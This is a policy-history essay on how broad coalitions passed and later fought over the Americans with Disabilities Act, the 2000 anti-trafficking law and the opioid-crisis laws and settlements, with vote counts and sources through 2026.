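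Business groups lobbied harder in the House, where the bill went through four committees. One dispute was over legal remedies. The bill gave disabled workers the same remedies as victims of race discrimination, and Democrats were trying to expand those remedies in a separate bill. James Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, proposed an amendment to keep the expansion out of the ADA. It failed by 192 votes to 227, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 479*. The House passed the whole bill the same day by 403 to 20, a much larger majority than some of its terms had.

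Activists had kept pressing for the bill through protests. On March 12, 1990, while the bill was in House committees, about 60 people left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol, including Jennifer Keelan, an eight-year-old with cerebral palsy. ADAPT, a group known for blocking buses without wheelchair lifts, organised the protest. Police arrested about 100 protesters inside the building the next day. The House passed the bill ten weeks later, but the Senate and the president had already backed it, so the protest may have affected the timing more than the outcome.

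The ADA is better evidence than the drinking age law against Schwartz and Paul's claim that consensus movements can't bring about change, because it imposed lasting costs on businesses that had money, lobbyists and votes in every district. Their argument would also predict that the movement had given up disruption to win broad support, but it had not. However, the sponsors reduced the costs until business groups could accept them, and a movement that refused to do so might have met much stronger resistance.

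### How the disability groups stayed together

Disability organisations had often competed with one another for limited public money. They could unite more easily behind a law against discrimination, because protecting deaf people did not reduce the protection left for people with epilepsy. Burgdorf's account in ADA Chronicles lists the groups whose support he hoped to win, from the Paralyzed Veterans of America to the American Civil Liberties Union.

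Many of these groups distrusted a council of Reagan appointees. The main coalition in Washington opposed Burgdorf's draft because it would have rewritten Section 504, whose regulations its members had just defended. They wanted the new law to leave Section 504 alone and apply its wording to the areas it didn't cover. Weicker and Harkin agreed, and they also dropped health insurance from the bill, partly because insurance was a major industry in Connecticut, Weicker's state.

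The borrowed wording defines people as disabled if they have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, have a record of one, or are treated by others as having one. Because the definition lists no diagnoses, a legislator who wants to exclude a group has to propose an explicit exception. In 1987 the Supreme Court had ruled that Section 504's definition could cover a teacher with tuberculosis. By the same reasoning, it could cover people with HIV.

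The groups in the coalition agreed that none would accept a law that sacrificed another, and a House vote in May 1990 tested that agreement. Jim Chapman, a Texas Democrat, proposed letting employers move workers with communicable diseases such as AIDS out of food-handling jobs without loss of pay. The House adopted his amendment by 199 votes to 187, as the Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported. Charlie Rose, a North Carolina Democrat, said he would not risk his family's health to prove that he was unprejudiced, but there was no evidence that HIV spread through food. Bush's health secretary, Louis Sullivan, called the amendment unnecessary and unjustified, while Bush took no position, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made the more careful argument that restaurants would lose frightened customers, whether or not the fear was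 reasonable.

The bill already allowed an employer to remove anyone who posed a "direct threat" to other people's health or safety, so Chapman's amendment would have changed the law only for workers who posed no such threat. It would also have made other people's fear a legal reason to move someone, and people with epilepsy or mental illness had long faced similar fear. Blind people and veterans in wheelchairs therefore had a principled reason to object, even though the amendment did not apply to most of them.

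The coalition and its sponsors in Congress decided not to support the ADA with the amendment in it, even though both chambers had passed the rest by huge margins. Negotiators from the House and Senate took it out, and the National Restaurant Association (1990) asked senators to put it back. Hatch then settled the dispute by proposing that the federal government publish a list of diseases that food handlers can transmit. Employers could reassign workers who had one of them, and state and local health rules for restaurants would stand. The Senate approved this 99 to 0, according to another Los Angeles Times (1990) report. This let senators vote for food safety, and HIV would not be on the list because the list would depend on medical evidence. Congress passed the final bill on July 12 and 13, and Bush signed it on July 26 before about 3,000 people.

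The coalition's solidarity had limits. The ADA excludes compulsive gamblers, people who currently use illegal drugs, and people with "gender identity disorders not resulting from physical impairments". Conservative senators insisted on exclusions of this kind in 1989, and the coalition accepted them to save the bill. Disability groups supported the people affected much less than they supported people with HIV.

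### Jobs, courts and the 2008 amendments

The ADA made many buildings and buses accessible, but economists have argued for years about its effect on employment. Thomas DeLeire estimated in 2000 that the employment rate of disabled men was on average 7.2 percentage points lower after the law passed. In 2001 Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found a sharp drop in employment among disabled men and among disabled women under 40 after the employment rules took effect. The drop was larger in states with more discrimination complaints, and in medium-sized firms than in small ones, many of which were exempt. Acemoglu and Angrist suggested that the cost of accommodations and the risk of lawsuits by dismissed workers had made employers less willing to hire disabled people.

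Critics replied that these studies counted people as disabled if they said that health limited their work. Someone who gets a good accommodation may stop reporting a limit, and the people still counted as disabled will then have a lower employment rate. Douglas Kruse and Lisa Schur (2003) tried 14 definitions of disability and found that employment fell under some and rose under others. Andrew Houtenville and Richard Burkhauser (2004) counted only people who reported a limitation in two surveys a year apart, and found that their employment began to fall in the mid-1980s, after Congress had made disability benefits easier to get. Christine Jolls and J. J. Prescott (2004) compared states that had required accommodations before the ADA with states that had not. They concluded that the requirement reduced employment at first but did not explain the later decline. The ADA probably did not cause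 a lasting fall in employment, but there is no good evidence that it caused the large rise its supporters had hoped for.

Courts also limited who could use the law. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), twin sisters sued after an airline refused to hire them as pilots because of their eyesight without glasses. The Supreme Court held that they weren't disabled, because they could see normally with glasses. Under this reasoning, an employer could reject someone for an impairment too mild for the law to cover. Many people with epilepsy or diabetes lost cases because medication controlled their symptoms.

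The parties still cooperated eighteen years after the original law, when disability and business groups negotiated a correction, the ADA Amendments Act of 2008. Harkin and Hatch sponsored it in the Senate. It required courts to read the definition of disability broadly and to ignore the benefits of medication and most other aids, though not ordinary glasses. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and President George W. Bush signed it.

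### How a treaty on the same subject failed

Four years later, on December 4, 2012, the Senate rejected the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which drew on the ADA. The treaty had seemed likely to win the same support, since George W. Bush's administration had helped negotiate it, President Barack Obama had signed it, and the elder Bush and the US Chamber of Commerce backed it. Dole, aged 89, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to ask for its approval. It fell a few votes short of the required two-thirds of senators present. All the senators who voted against it were Republicans, including Hatch.

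The opponents said they supported disabled people and objected to the United Nations. Michael Farris, who led a legal association for homeschooling parents, was among the most effective. The treaty makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in decisions about disabled children, and Farris argued that officials could use this clause to overrule parents who wanted to homeschool a disabled child. Rick Santorum, a former senator, made a similar case with his disabled daughter beside him, so having a disabled relative did not always lead people to support the treaty. Others feared that a UN committee would interfere in American law, or that the treaty's language on reproductive health would promote abortion.

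These fears had little basis in what the Senate was voting on. The committee could only make recommendations, and under the Senate's proposed terms of approval, the treaty would create no rights enforceable in American courts. But a Republican senator risked little by rejecting it, since the ADA would remain in force. Approving it could anger home-schooling parents and other conservative activists, who vote in primaries. More than 30 Republican senators had promised to oppose any treaty brought up between the November election and the new Congress, so some of the votes may have had nothing to do with disability. Dole had been out of the Senate for 16 years, and senators now had to weigh his endorsement against those of people who could affect their next nomination.

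### The states' suit over Section 504

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued new Section 504 regulations for health and human services. Their introduction said that gender dysphoria, distress at a mismatch between a person's gender identity and sex at birth, may be a disability. Seventeen Republican-led states sued that September, according to News From The States' *Missouri drops out of lawsuit challenging federal disability rights protections*. This reopened the question that the 1990 exclusions had been meant to settle.

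The suit went well beyond gender: the states also argued that Section 504 itself was unconstitutional, a claim they withdrew after protests from disabled people, according to DREDF's *Texas v. Kennedy Joint Statement* (2026). The 17 attorneys general declared their support for the law, according to an Associated Press headline in *Texas v. Kennedy (formerly Texas v. Becerra)*, an index to the case by The Arc, a disability group. Eight states left the suit after the Trump administration proposed to exclude gender dysphoria. In January 2026 the remaining nine filed a new complaint against the "integration mandate", the requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. In practice this often means paying for care at home instead of in an institution.

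The nine states argued that the mandate went beyond the statute and broke the constitutional limits on conditions attached to federal money, limits the Supreme Court had also applied to the drinking age. Collier's *Montana part of multi-state lawsuit over Section 504 changes, advocates raise concerns* reported that the office of Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, also said the rule kept states from expanding or experimenting with services and gave them a reason to cut services to avoid liability. Advocates replied that without the rule people might have to enter a nursing home before they could claim help to live outside one. Kansas withdrew in June, according to KMUW's *Kansas drops out of lawsuit targeting senior and disability rights* (2026). Indiana had also left. Its attorney general, Todd Rokita, said in a statement that he had aimed to stop gender dysphoria from counting as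 a disability and that Trump had resolved the matter, according to Texas Public Radio's *A Texas-led federal lawsuit could affect disability rights* (2026).

The federal government then changed sides. On June 18, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that neither Section 504 nor the ADA imposes an integration mandate on states in their treatment of people with mental disabilities. On September 1, the health department and the five remaining states (Texas, Alaska, Louisiana, Montana and Florida) asked the court to strike out the integration provisions (State of Texas and HHS, *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment*, 2026). The judge agreed on September 23.

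The conflict among officials over Section 504 now follows party lines more closely than the votes of 1990 or 2008 did. It is not yet partisan capture, since 12 of the 17 Republican-led states dropped out of the lawsuit and their attorneys general had felt they needed to declare support for the law while suing over it. As with the treaty, opponents objected to federal power and to a second, more divisive cause, this time transgender rights.

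Federal regulations had contained integration provisions since 1977, according to DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026). The order removes them only from the health department's rules. It leaves in place the statutes, other agencies' regulations and earlier court decisions, including *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification is discrimination. Disabled people can still sue under those decisions, but they can no longer count on the federal government to take their side.

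## Why did evangelicals and feminists unite behind the 2000 anti-trafficking law?

Unlike the disability groups, which had wanted one law for much the same reasons, the groups behind the Trafficking Victims Protection Act (TVPA) of 2000 differed in their reasons for supporting it. They also didn't fully agree on what human trafficking was. The term broadly means using force or deception to put people to work, whether in brothels, factories, fields or private homes. The act's supporters included evangelicals (Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible) and feminist organisations that had fought them over abortion for years.

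The alliance grew out of an earlier campaign for religious freedom. Michael Horowitz of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, had brought Christian and Jewish groups together behind the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998, which made freedom from religious persecution an aim of American foreign policy. The magazine Christianity Today reported in 2000 that he then took up trafficking after reading a headline from Israel about traffickers bringing 100,000 women out of Russia.

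Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas (2012), in *Underlying Motives, Moral Agendas and Unlikely Partnerships*, interviewed 21 people who were involved in making the law. Some said the religious freedom campaigners had looked for another human rights cause, preferably one the left was neglecting, though one thought they had come across the issue without looking for it. One interviewee had a theory that the hard left and the hard right together could "capture the soft middle". Looking for a cause in this way was nearly the reverse of MADD's history, in which the grievance came first and the political allies later.

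Evangelical leaders were drawn to causes such as anti-trafficking partly because they wanted to achieve results. According to Bewley's *A New Form of “Ideological Capture”* (2014), Richard Cizik of the National Association of Evangelicals thought their public statements of the 1980s had achieved nothing, and by 2003 he believed that evangelicals cared more about "making a difference".

The organisers agreed to leave abortion out. They also concluded that the religious and feminist groups would never work as "one happy coalition", so each group worked through a single go-between and rarely dealt with the others directly.

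### What each side wanted

| Participants | Main aims |
|---|---|
| Evangelical and conservative Catholic groups | Treat all prostitution as trafficking, and make it a priority of foreign policy |
| Equality Now and allied feminist groups | Treat all prostitution as trafficking, but punish pimps and traffickers rather than the women |
| Liberal feminists and the Clinton administration | Keep voluntary sex work out of the definition |
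| Organisations that helped victims, and some officials | Provide services and protection, including for victims of forced labour outside the sex trade |
| Chris Smith (Republican, New Jersey) and Sam Brownback (Republican, Kansas) | Stop the sex trafficking of women and children |
| Sam Gejdenson (Democrat, Connecticut) and Paul Wellstone (Democrat, Minnesota) | Cover forced labour in every industry |

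Smith and Gejdenson sponsored the bill in the House, and Brownback and Wellstone sponsored it in the Senate. Smith's first version largely ignored forced labour outside prostitution. He and Brownback agreed to widen the bill under pressure from the two Democrats, Gejdenson and Wellstone, but kept describing it as a measure against the sex trade.

The harder quarrel was over whether all prostitution is trafficking. People who thought so called themselves abolitionists, after the campaigners against slavery, and held that nobody truly consents to prostitution. Jacqueline Berman's *U.S. Antitrafficking in Persons Policy* (2006) lists both Equality Now, a feminist group, and Concerned Women for America, a conservative Christian group, as holding this view. But the feminists saw prostitution as men's violence against women, while the conservatives also saw it as a sin and an offence against each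 person's God-given dignity. Other feminists replied that some adults choose sex work, often because their other options are worse, and that the wrong lies in force, deceit and debt.

The quarrel became public in January 2000, when the Clinton administration was negotiating a United Nations treaty on trafficking and wanted its definition to leave out "voluntary prostitution". Evangelical leaders, including Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention and Chuck Colson of Prison Fellowship, wrote to object. Ten feminists objected in a separate letter. They included Gloria Steinem and the presidents of the National Organization for Women and Planned Parenthood, the country's best-known abortion provider.

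Colson and William Bennett, a former Republican education secretary, then blamed Hillary Clinton in *The Wall Street Journal*. Equality Now, which had helped organise the feminist opposition, called their column a cynical exploitation of the issue. The feminists were willing to embarrass a Democratic administration over one definition, but not to help Republicans campaign against that administration.

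### Two definitions in one law

The sponsors worked around the dispute by defining trafficking twice. The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Victims of Trafficking and Violence Protection Act of 2000* (2000) defines "sex trafficking" as the "recruitment, harboring, transportation, provision, or obtaining of a person" for a commercial sex act, one for which someone gives or receives something of value. This definition doesn't mention consent. "Severe forms of trafficking" cover commercial sex that is "induced by force, fraud, or coercion" or involves anyone under 18. They also cover using force, fraud or coercion to subject someone to servitude, debt bondage or slavery in any kind of work.

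Suppose a man recruits a 25-year-old woman for a brothel. He tells her truthfully what the work and the pay will be, and she can leave whenever she likes. This is sex trafficking under the first definition, and she is legally a "victim of trafficking". But it isn't a severe form of trafficking, because she is an adult and he has used no force, fraud or coercion. He may have broken other laws, but he hasn't committed the new federal crime of sex trafficking, and she can't claim the act's main benefits.

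Now suppose he warns her that his friends will hurt her sister if she leaves. Coercion includes a threat of serious harm to "any person", so if the threat keeps her selling sex, both definitions apply. He could go to prison for many years. If she is a foreigner, she can get the same public benefits as a refugee. She can also apply for a T visa, a temporary permit that can lead to permanent residence, if deportation would cause her extreme hardship and she cooperates with investigators' reasonable requests. If she were 17, he would be guilty even without a threat.

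The abolitionists got a federal law that defined any recruitment for prostitution as trafficking, but their opponents limited its criminal penalties to cases involving force, fraud, coercion or minors. Some abolitionist groups disliked the compromise, but one coalition member told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that "it was that or nothing". Bewley thinks the broader definition had little practical effect and was mainly a symbolic victory. This probably made the compromise work, since each side could describe the law accurately to its own supporters and leave out what the other side had won.

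### How good is 371 to 1 as evidence?

The House approved the final text by 371 votes to 1 on October 6, 2000, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 1124* (2000). The only no vote came from Mark Sanford, a South Carolina Republican and strict fiscal conservative. The Senate approved it 95 to 0 five days later, and President Bill Clinton signed it on October 28.

These totals overstate the agreement on trafficking, because members were voting on a package that also renewed the Violence Against Women Act (VAWA), which funds shelters and the prosecution of domestic violence and had expired the week before. The package also included three unrelated measures, one of them on internet alcohol sales. John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, complained in the Congressional Record (2000) that he had wanted a clean bill, and said he was voting yes with some reluctance. However, the House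 had passed an earlier version of the trafficking bill by voice vote in May, so few members can have strongly opposed it.

The law faced little organized opposition, because traffickers don't lobby and the sponsors had softened the provisions that others objected to. The administration had opposed automatic sanctions on countries that tolerated trafficking, and the final act let the president waive cuts in foreign aid. Advocates of lower immigration had disliked a provision allowing victims to apply for asylum, and the final act instead provided T visas, limited to 5,000 victims a year. No large American industry faced costs like those the ADA imposed on shops and employers, so the TVPA is weaker evidence than the ADA against Schwartz and Paul's claim about consensus movements.

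### The pledge and the bishops' grant

George W. Bush, who got at least 40 percent of his votes from white evangelicals, became president in 2001. Authorised spending against trafficking rose from $31.8 million that year to more than $100 million in 2009, and much of the grant money went to religious groups. When Congress renewed the TVPA in 2003, it required grant recipients to state in writing that they did not support legalising prostitution. The 2000 definitions had let organisations with opposite views on prostitution work under the same law, but the 2003 requirement limited grants to those that took the abolitionists' side.

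Some of the original allies were angry. One told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that a "weird agenda" against prostitution had hijacked a movement against slavery. In 2007 the abolitionists asked Congress to treat pimping within the United States as trafficking. Christianity Today's *Group Wants to Add Pimping to Anti Trafficking Bill* (2007) reported that Steinem and Southern Baptist leaders were on the same side again. Ann Jordan of Global Rights, a human rights group, objected that the proposal treated all prostitutes as victims. Congress kept the distinction between two levels of victim, which is still in *22 U.S.C. § 7102*.

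Feminists disagreed with one another about prostitution, so that dispute never divided the parties. The dispute over abortion did, because the parties had already taken opposite sides on it.

Early in 2011 Live Action, an anti-abortion group, sent people posing as sex traffickers to at least 12 Planned Parenthood clinics and released videos of staff appearing to advise them. Planned Parenthood said most of the videos were doctored, but it fired a clinic manager in New Jersey. Republicans in Congress accused the organisation of aiding traffickers, eleven years after its president signed the feminists' letter.

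A larger fight followed over a grant. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops had run federal services for trafficking victims since 2006, under a contract worth about $16 million, but refused to pay for abortion or contraception. In May 2011 President Barack Obama's health department announced a "strong preference" for groups that would offer victims all legal reproductive care. In October the department rejected the bishops' proposal for a new grant, though reviewers had given it the second-highest score. The money at stake was about 4 percent of the anti-trafficking funds authorised that year.

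Smith called the decision "pro-abortion favoritism". He introduced a renewal bill with a conscience clause, which would have barred the government from denying money to groups because of their religious or moral objections. It attracted 16 co-sponsors, all Republicans. His bill of the previous summer had more than 40. Both sides argued mainly about the women's control over their own decisions, rather than whether abortion was wrong. Steven Wagner, who had run the health department's trafficking programme under Bush, said a woman under a trafficker's control could not consent to an abortion. The American Civil Liberties Union replied that making her own decisions would help a survivor regain control of her life. Many of the women concerned had already escaped their traffickers, which weakens Wagner's argument.

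The TVPA's authorisation expired during this dispute, although its crimes and visas stayed in force. In February 2013 Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, offered the renewal as an amendment to VAWA. The Senate adopted the amendment by 93 to 5 and then passed VAWA by 78 to 22. In the House, 138 Republicans voted no, including Smith, who thus voted against renewing his own law. Many of them had other objections to VAWA. Combining the two bills had helped produce near-unanimity in 2000, but in 2013 it lost the trafficking law Republican votes.

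### From the 2015 dispute to 2026

A dispute over abortion delayed another trafficking bill in 2015. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, proposed a fund for victims, financed by charges on convicted offenders. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in March after they noticed that it extended the long-standing ban on federal money for most abortions to this fund, although they had voted for the same text in committee. Negotiators then agreed to pay for victims' medical care with money the ban already covered and to spend the offenders' payments on other services. No one had to change position on abortion, and both parties could say they had given nothing away. The Senate passed the bill 99 to 0 in April.

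The dispute over definitions resumed in 2018 with a law known as FOSTA, which passed the House by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. Section 230 of a 1996 law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and FOSTA removed some of this protection in cases of sex trafficking. FOSTA also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, even if prosecutors could not prove force, fraud or coercion. This gave the abolitionists a kind of criminal penalty that the 2000 compromise had left out. Sex workers objected that they used such sites to screen customers and would be less safe without them, but they had few allies in either party.

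Renewals have slowed since then. In an August 2026 copy of the U.S. Code, the newest amendment to the TVPA is an act of January 2023. The House passed another renewal by 414 to 11 in February 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it, and Smith reintroduced it in 2025. The large House majority suggests that the delay is not mainly a party dispute.

### Was the agreement worth having?

Critics argue that the coalition held together only because its terms were vague. Chuang, in *Rescuing Trafficking from Ideological Capture*, points out that advocates were still fighting over voluntary prostitution a decade after the law passed. Fudge (2025), in *From White Slavery to Human Trafficking*, argues that negotiators designed the UN treaty's definition to accommodate the same disagreement, and that this led to legal instability. The charge of vagueness fits the treaty better than the American act,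 whose two definitions are fairly precise. The act did not settle which activities the government would pay for, and later administrations could decide that without consulting the whole coalition.

The statistics were weak as well. Congress stated in the act that traffickers brought about 50,000 women and children into the United States each year. The Congressional Research Service's *Trafficking in Persons* cites a later official estimate of up to 17,500 people. Neither figure came from a count of victims, so the lower one doesn't show that trafficking fell. Victims hide and rarely identify themselves, so any total is doubtful. Still, a number that nobody could check was useful to the coalition, because its members disagreed about whom to count.

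The sociologist Elizabeth Bernstein (2010), drawing partly on 28 interviews with movement leaders, argues that conservative ideas about sex and a shared faith in punishment united the evangelicals and feminists. Both groups called for harsher penalties for traffickers, prostitutes' customers and foreign governments. Chuang adds that the abolitionists' approach did not address the poor labour protections and limited routes for legal migration that expose workers to exploitation.

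The coalition's defenders judge it by its results. Political scientist Allen Hertzke's history of the coalition, *Freeing God's Children* (2004), credits evangelicals and their allies with making the government act on abuses it had neglected. Vague wording had not fooled supporters of a later renewal into thinking they agreed. They acknowledged in a joint letter that they "differ on many issues, often sharply", Baptist Press reported.

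The defenders can also point to the TVPA's separate crime of forced labour, a change that had nothing to do with prostitution. In 1988 the Supreme Court had read the federal ban on involuntary servitude as covering only physical or legal coercion, so an employer who kept a farm worker in place by other threats or by deception could escape conviction. The new crime covers such schemes. Wellstone and Gejdenson had insisted on including labour, but without the two-level definition there might have been no bill to include it in. Congress could not make the executive branch give labour cases as much attention as sex trafficking, however, and under Bush the sex trade received most of it.

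## How did the response to the opioid crisis stay bipartisan?

By the mid-2010s almost all members of Congress represented families who had lost someone to opioids, a class of addictive painkillers that includes morphine, heroin and fentanyl. Most of the early deaths came from prescription pills such as OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Around 2010 doctors began prescribing more carefully, Purdue made its pill harder to crush, and many users turned to heroin. From about 2013 dealers increasingly sold fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin and cheap to make.

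Deaths from all drug overdoses peaked at nearly 110,000 in 2022, according to CBS News' *Overdose deaths fall for 3rd straight year amid a changing drug supply*. By 2025 they had fallen to 69,973. Opioids were involved in 44,564 of these, down from 55,296 a year earlier, according to provisional federal data reported in Reuters' *US drug overdose deaths dropped for third straight year in 2025* (2026). Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports a further fall to nearly 68,000 in the year to March 2026, although deaths rose in 430 counties.

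Heavy opioid prescribing was more common in Republican areas, but deaths have been spread more evenly between the parties. *High Opioid-Use Counties Voted Trump in 2016* (Hlavinka, 2018) describes a study of 3,100 counties, which found that Donald Trump did better where more people on Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, took prescription opioids for 90 days or more. Income, disability, unemployment and similar conditions accounted for about two-thirds of the association. The study measured legal prescriptions, not deaths. Good Authority's *What do Americans think should be done about the opioid crisis?* names West Virginia, New Hampshire and Ohio as the states where the crisis was most acute. In 2016 Trump won West Virginia easily and Ohio comfortably, and Hillary Clinton narrowly won New Hampshire. The highest county death rate that Jennings could calculate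 was 173 per 100,000 residents, in Rio Arriba County, New Mexico, which votes Democratic. The rate was 82 in Baltimore, which also votes Democratic.

### Parents, doctors and officials

No organisation led the response the way MADD led the campaign against drunk driving. Ed Bisch, a Philadelphia father, started a website about OxyContin after his 18-year-old son died in 2001. The same year Art Van Zee, a doctor in a Virginia coal town, began petitioning the government to take the drug off the market. Gary Mendell, a hotel executive whose son had been addicted, founded a national charity called Shatterproof. Kimberly Douglas founded Black Moms Against Overdose after her 17-year-old son died, according to HealthDay's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Fell to Pre-Pandemic Levels in 2025* (2026).

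Some politicians had also seen addiction in their own families. Two Republicans who ran for president in 2016 spoke about it to voters, Jeb Bush about his daughter's addiction and Carly Fiorina about her stepdaughter's death. The people affected by the crisis wanted different things, and nobody had the authority to negotiate for all of them, so members of Congress could take up whichever demands suited them.

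### Four votes in Congress

The table shows how Congress voted on the main laws. So few members voted against the 2016 and 2018 laws that, even if they all came from one party, nearly everyone in that party who voted was in favour. The party counts for 2025 come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday June 4th 2025* (2025) and its summary for June 12 (2025).

| Law | House Republicans | House Democrats | Senate |
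|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act, 2016 | at most 5 against | at most 5 against | 92–2 |
| SUPPORT Act, 2018 | at most 8 against | at most 8 against | 98–1 |
| SUPPORT Act renewal, 2025 | 188–27 | 178–30 | no recorded vote |
| HALT Fentanyl Act, 2025 | 217–1 | 104–103 | 84–16 |

The 2016 act set up grants for treatment and for naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose. It also let nurse practitioners and physician assistants prescribe buprenorphine, a medicine that reduces craving. The parties mainly disagreed about money. The act authorised spending of about $181 million a year but did not provide the money. Democrats asked for $920 million up front, Republicans refused, and almost all Democrats voted for the bill anyway. Congress provided $1 billion over two years in a separate law that December.

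The SUPPORT Act combined dozens of smaller bills. It required Medicaid to cover medicines for opioid addiction, let Medicaid pay for short stays in larger residential treatment centres, and tightened checks on foreign parcels, which were then a common route for Chinese fentanyl. Republicans had tried the year before to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which had extended Medicaid to millions of poor adults, some of them addicted to opioids. The SUPPORT Act avoided that dispute and left out a Democratic proposal to spend $100 billion on addiction over ten years. Brookings (2024) describes the efforts to widen treatment under the last four administrations as "often surprisingly bipartisan". Leaving out the contested measures helps explain this, since the bills mostly funded services that both parties already liked.

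The SUPPORT Act lapsed in September 2023, and Congress took more than two years to renew it, although it kept funding most of the programmes. Ripon Advance's *Cassidy's bill supporting federal substance abuse, mental health programs signed into law* lists sponsors of the renewal from both sides. In the House they were Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat whose mother had been addicted to opioids. In the Senate they were Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. The renewal runs through fiscal 2030, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Opposition in the House had grown from 8 votes to 57, but it was about equally common in both parties.

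### How Purdue and the Sacklers came to be blamed

Purdue's sales staff told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids because it released the drug slowly. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate and three executives pleaded guilty to federal charges over such claims. In 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to misleading regulators and paying kickbacks to doctors.

Before 2017, the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, were better known for giving money to museums than for selling OxyContin. Between 2017 and 2019, magazine articles traced their fortune to the drug, and the photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to it, led protests inside the museums. Massachusetts also sued members of the family by name. The state's lawyers published a 2001 email in which Richard Sackler, who wanted the public to blame people who were addicted, wrote that Purdue should "hammer on the abusers". The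 publication of the email made it easier for the public to blame him for the crisis.

Some evidence supports the charge against Purdue. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert et al., 2022) compares most of the country with five states that had required doctors to write prescriptions for strong opioids on triplicate forms, with one copy going to the state. Purdue expected doctors in those five states to avoid OxyContin, so it marketed the drug less there. OxyContin sales per person were more than twice as high in the other states, and overdose deaths afterwards rose much faster there. OxyContin was always a small share of opioid prescriptions, as the Sackler family's defenders point out, but that is a better argument for suing other companies as well than for excusing Purdue.

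### Who paid, and how the money was divided

Counties and cities began suing opioid makers in 2014. State attorneys general of both parties followed, including a Democrat in Mississippi in 2015 and a Republican, Mike DeWine, in Ohio in 2017. DeWine had earlier sponsored the stricter alcohol limit in the Senate. A federal judge in Cleveland eventually oversaw about 3,000 local cases, and the companies chose to settle nationally.

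| Who paid | Alleged fault | National settlement |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health, AmerisourceBergen | Shipped suspiciously large orders to pharmacies | Up to $21 billion |
| CVS, Walgreens, Walmart | Filled suspicious prescriptions | Up to about $14 billion |
| Purdue and the Sacklers | Misleading marketing | $7.4 billion |
| Teva, Allergan | Misleading marketing | Up to about $6.6 billion |
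| Johnson & Johnson | Misleading marketing | Up to $5 billion |

The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised Purdue on selling opioids, also paid, under a $125 million agreement with Purdue that a judge approved in April 2026 (Wittenberg, 2026, *Purdue's $125M McKinsey Deal Gets OK Ahead Of Ch. 11 Exit*).

The 2022 settlement with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson based each state's share on its population, its overdose deaths, the number of people addicted and the quantity of opioids shipped there. States then split the money with their local governments. They had to spend at least 85 percent on addressing the opioid crisis, a condition meant to stop legislatures from using the money to cover budget shortfalls.

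Settling with Purdue took longer because the attorneys general disagreed about how hard to press the Sackler family. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and in 2021 a judge approved a plan under which the Sacklers would pay $4.3 billion over nine years and nobody could sue them over opioids again. Eight states and the District of Columbia objected and appealed, according to *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026), from the Connecticut Attorney General's office. All nine had Democratic attorneys general. Most Republican attorneys general, and many Democratic ones, preferred to take the money sooner.

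The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2024 that a bankruptcy court could not cancel claims against the Sacklers without the claimants' consent, because the family had not filed for bankruptcy itself. The five-to-four vote did not follow the usual ideological lines. Neil Gorsuch, a conservative, wrote the opinion and Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal, joined it, while Brett Kavanaugh, also a conservative, wrote a dissent that two liberals joined.

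Fifty-five attorneys general, from every eligible state and territory, signed a new plan in 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026. The Sacklers pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years, and Purdue pays about $900 million at once. Holding out raised the family's payment by about half. However, the money will arrive over a longer period, and treatment programmes waited nearly five more years for any of it.

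Purdue no longer exists. Its factories belong to Knoa Pharma, which is owned by a nonprofit foundation and barred from advertising opioids or lobbying, according to the New York Attorney General's office in *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*. Most of the settlement money goes to state and local governments. Individual victims get $865 million, and Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* mentions their frustration with the obstacles to claiming it.

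The settlements imposed costs on some of the country's largest companies without a vote in Congress. They also let both parties blame companies rather than drug users, although a shared corporate opponent does not always keep a cause bipartisan.

### Did sympathy depend on race?

Many critics think the parties agreed on treatment because they pictured the victims as white. These critics usually contrast it with the response to crack, a smokable form of cocaine that spread in poor Black neighbourhoods in the 1980s. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for selling 5 grams of crack, but it took 500 grams of powder cocaine, which more white people used, to get the same sentence.

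*The War on Drugs That Wasn't* (Netherland and Hansen, 2016) compared 100 press articles from 2001 and 2011, half on heroin and half on prescription opioids. Reporters tended to describe white suburban pill users as people with families and promising futures who had met with misfortune. They tended to describe Black and Latino heroin users as criminals, often without telling their life stories.

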